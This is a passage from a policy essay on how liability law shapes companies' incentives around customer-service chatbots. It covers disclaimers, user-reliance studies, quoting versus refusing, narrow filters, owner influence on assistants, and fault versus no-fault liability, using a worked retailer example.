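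Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, however, so the real incentive depends on how often they do. Oak & Son is too small for AB 1609 to apply, but an older California statute prohibits anyone from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. National Law Review notes that this statute also relies on state enforcement. By contrast, users of companion chatbots, which simulate human intimacy, can sue under a separate law for $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees. That law exempts customer-service bots.

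### Warnings and what readers do with them

Advertising an assistant as factual or reliable can increase a company's legal risk if the assistant is wrong. The Hamburg judges gave Grok's claim extra weight because its posts were presented as fact-based. A company can avoid this added risk by making no general claims about accuracy, or only claims it can support with test results.

Disclaimers have had mixed results. They helped OpenAI in *Walters* and the developer in the Hangzhou case, which both involved general-purpose assistants. They did not help Google in Munich, and the Hamm judges rejected the related argument that customers know AI makes mistakes. A general notice costs almost nothing, so a company has reason to add one even if it works only in some courts.

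A disclaimer can weaken a company's incentive to improve its assistant. Suppose a notice defeats half the claims against the retailer without changing what its customers believe. The retailer's payments fall to $32,500, and the $200,000 safeguard now saves it only $26,000. Customers lose as much as before. The notice would protect customers only if it led them to check answers before acting on them.

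Experiments suggest that labels and warnings often don't have that effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels didn't significantly change that shift or how accurate readers thought the message was, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. This gives some support to the Hamm judges' view that people do not discount a text merely because a machine wrote it. However, people may treat a policy argument differently from an answer about refunds, since they can judge an argument for themselves.

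*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested reliance more directly by having 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test or estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The study compared three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. They reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to follow the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding wrongly.

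A standing notice is the same under right and wrong answers, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. Doubt about a particular answer is more informative. In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

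These results would favor an assistant that admits doubt about a specific return period over one with a notice under every reply. The law rewards this somewhat, because it is less reasonable for a customer to rely on an answer that the chatbot has marked as uncertain. But a company could exploit this by having its chatbot begin every answer with "I'm not sure." None of these experiments varied the chatbot's name, so they do not show whether people would trust "Sofia" more than "Oak & Son's assistant."

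### Quoting, refusing and passing customers on

Quoting is probably the safest way for a chatbot to give a useful answer. Displaying the relevant paragraph of the returns page unchanged leaves Sofia much less room to invent something. The paragraph may be out of date, but then the shop has published the same error on its website and would be responsible for it anyway.

Paraphrasing a page and linking to it protects a company much less than quoting the page exactly, as Air Canada found when its chatbot contradicted the page it linked to. When an assistant reports what other websites contain, an exact quotation also helps the company argue that the words are somebody else's.

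A company can avoid nearly all legal exposure from its chatbot by having it give noncommittal answers. If Sofia answers, "I can't confirm return terms, please check the returns page," she has promised nothing and stated nothing false. For a company that cares only about avoiding legal claims, this kind of answer is the best response to any difficult question.

Passing the customer to an employee costs more but can solve the problem. The employee can look up the policy, correct the chatbot's answer before the customer pays, or approve an exception. Such a correction should defeat a later claim that the customer relied on the chatbot. But employees can also leave out information, as the Air Canada employee Moffatt phoned may have done.

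The way a supplier charges for a chatbot can influence how often it transfers customers to staff. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building such transfers into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. Under that pricing, a shop saves the fee when the chatbot transfers a customer, though it still has to pay the employee. The supplier earns nothing from that conversation, so it has a reason to build a chatbot that finishes as many conversations as possible itself.

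### Filters, evasion and distance

In the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the Hamm judges let Aesthetify decide how to comply. They pointed out that its directors could even complete the specialist training themselves.

Aesthetify's filter on the word "Facharzt" stopped the three false titles, but it would also suppress truthful answers about the specialists the company had employed. It would not stop the chatbot from inventing a university post or years of experience for the directors.

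The retailer would be tempted to make the same choice. Suppose a court has prohibited one false promise, and the retailer expects $200,000 in fines for repeating it. A $5,000 filter that blocks the promise removes the risk of fines. The $200,000 safeguard would then save at most the original $52,000, so the retailer buys the filter and leaves the other errors alone. Narrow fixes are a problem when a company fixes only what somebody has already complained about, but they can also be useful. A return period, for example, is a single number, and a program that always inserts the correct number may be better than a more capable model that has to generate it.

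Companies also have a reason to prefer errors that wrongly deny customers something. If Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that the airline had no bereavement fare, he might have paid full price and never learned of the mistake. His loss would have been the same, but there would have been no promise to enforce and probably no claim. Cursor's invented one-device rule was an error of this kind, although it came to light because many users noticed it. A company that cannot eliminate errors can therefore pay less in claims by instructing its chatbot to say no when the answer is unclear.

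German unfair competition law handles these errors better, because a consumer association can sue over a misleading refusal as well as a misleading promise. Competition also limits evasion, if customers behave as they told Parloa's pollsters they would. Companies have their own reason to avoid it, since a chatbot that never answers the question saves them little work.

A company that rents a chatbot it cannot adjust, hoping to deny control over it, has chosen a poor strategy. The defense would probably fail, and the company could stop a false statement quickly only by switching the chatbot off, which makes continued violations more likely.

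Avoiding knowledge protects a company from liability better than avoiding control does, because ratification and actual malice both depend largely on what the company knew. This gives companies a reason not to look closely at their logs, though courts can weaken that incentive by expecting companies to investigate obvious warning signs.

### Whether the law rewards independence from the owner

These incentives have little to do with whether an assistant repeats its owner's opinions. When Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering "Israel," it made no promise, and a person who reads an opinion usually loses no money by it, so nobody has a loss to claim for. A user who received an independent answer to the same question would have been in the same legal position.

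The law is much stricter when an assistant imitates an outsider than when it speaks as its developer or owner. An actor whose voice or name an assistant uses without permission can complain about the use itself, and many American states give people control over commercial uses of their identity. When an assistant writes as its owner, the owner is the person most likely to object and, like Nora Hale, rarely needs to sue.

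Readers could argue that they were deceived. xAI advertised a "truth-seeking" assistant, and the FTC chairman has supported a case against a company that misled consumers about what its AI could do. A consumer protection case would be plausible if a company promised that its assistant was independent of its owner while instructing it to follow the owner's views. "Truth-seeking" is a vaguer claim, which the company could call ordinary advertising talk.

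The closest thing to a direct reward is a rule for government purchases. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason not to instruct its model to echo a politically active owner. But because the rule covers only intentional choices, it would not cover Grok 4's behavior if Willison was right that nobody had meant the model to consult Musk's posts.

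A general legal duty of independence would face constitutional objections in the United States, where a newspaper's owner is free to choose which candidate the paper endorses. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI outputs probably have First Amendment protection too. Requiring a company to disclose its owner's influence would restrict speech less than banning that influence, but the requirement could still face a challenge. Developers' own rules on identity and objectivity currently discourage echoing more than the law does, but developers can change them.

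### Full responsibility or liability for fault

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for inaccurate summaries written by people it hires and bound by contracts its human representatives sign in its name. If using AI excused the company in the same situations, the company would have a reason to replace careful staff with unreliable software that is cheaper and relieves it of liability.

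If liability makes AI lawyers or doctors unprofitable, Schneier and Sanders are "OK with this outcome," because they think the law does not have to accommodate systems that people cannot trust. They cite tests in which about 10 percent of Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes, and calculate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries per second. That figure assumes every search produces an overview. One false overview described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing Google in Ontario.

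The comparison with human staff leads to a slightly less strict rule than it first appears to. An employer must generally honor a promise that a clerk had apparent authority to make, but is liable for a clerk's misinformation mainly when the clerk was careless. A program cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would remove this problem by treating everything an AI does as if the deploying company had done it, regardless of fault. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. If an AI assistant misstates a return period, a judge could more simply ask whether a clerk who gave the same answer would have been careless. Usually the clerk would have been, because they could have looked up the policy.

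The post also argues that liability without fault leads companies to reduce harm, whereas a fault rule leads them to build procedures that make them look blameless. This concern is reasonable because a company can document its training courses and review meetings more easily than it can prove that its chatbot gives correct answers.

a16z makes the opposing case. It agrees that AI should not be a blanket defense, but it wants liability to be proportionate and to fall on whoever is mainly responsible for the harm. A developer facing liability for every misuse could reduce its risk by restricting what users can type, refusing whole categories of requests or making answers more generic. Each measure would also affect the many users who had done nothing wrong. Large companies could absorb the remaining legal risk more easily than startups, so strict rules might leave the market to a few incumbents.

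Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would benefit from such a policy, and the guide offers little evidence of how large these effects would be. Its main examples also concern people who use a general-purpose model to break the law. Holding the user responsible makes sense in those cases, but not when a customer asks a shop's chatbot an honest question and receives a false answer.

Some of its proposals would help with the incentives described above. One would protect developers from extra liability for anticipating harm and building protections, so claimants could not use a new filter as proof that the company should have acted sooner. Another would require a claimant to show that a safer design existed whose benefits outweighed its costs.

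The retailer's safeguard would pass that test. It also meets the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The safeguard costs $200,000 and prevents $520,000 of losses, so a retailer that refuses to buy it is careless. But that retailer still pays only the customers who claim, a total of $65,000. If it buys the safeguard, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining errors, so it saves the full $65,000. Under full responsibility, it saves $52,000. Both savings are far below $200,000, so changing the standard of liability would not by itself make the retailer buy the safeguard.

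Fault matters indirectly because it is expensive to prove. A customer who lost $650 is unlikely to demand the retailer's test records or hire an expert on language models. If the expense reduced the share of customers who claim from 10 percent to 2 percent, the retailer would pay only $13,000. Full responsibility is therefore more practical for small claims, because the transcript may be all the evidence a customer needs.

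The choice of rule matters more when the retailer, having bought the safeguard, decides whether to keep the chatbot. The remaining 200 false promises cost customers $130,000 a year. Suppose the chatbot saves the retailer $100,000 a year after all its other costs. If every affected customer recovered their loss, the retailer would be $30,000 worse off and would switch the chatbot off. Under a fault rule, it would keep the chatbot, and its customers would bear the $130,000 loss.

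Schneier and Sanders could say that this chatbot should not exist because it costs customers more than it saves the company. a16z could reply that this calculation omits the benefit to everyone else. If immediate answers are worth an average of 10 cents per chat to customers, they add $100,000, and the chatbot does more good than harm. Holding the retailer fully responsible would then remove a useful service unless the retailer could recover some of that value through its prices. The better rule therefore depends partly on how the chatbot is used, since a wrong answer about surgery is far harder to justify by convenience than one about delivery.

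Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. One would give companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and published information about their systems. The retailer would then buy the safeguard if the auditor required it, but would have little reason to do more. The other is a no-fault scheme that compensates people quickly without deciding who was to blame. If customers could claim with a short form, the share who did so might rise above the 38.5 percent at which the safeguard pays for itself. But the scheme would give the retailer a reason to buy the safeguard only if its contributions rose with the number of errors its chatbot made, because a flat fee would be the same with or without the safeguard.
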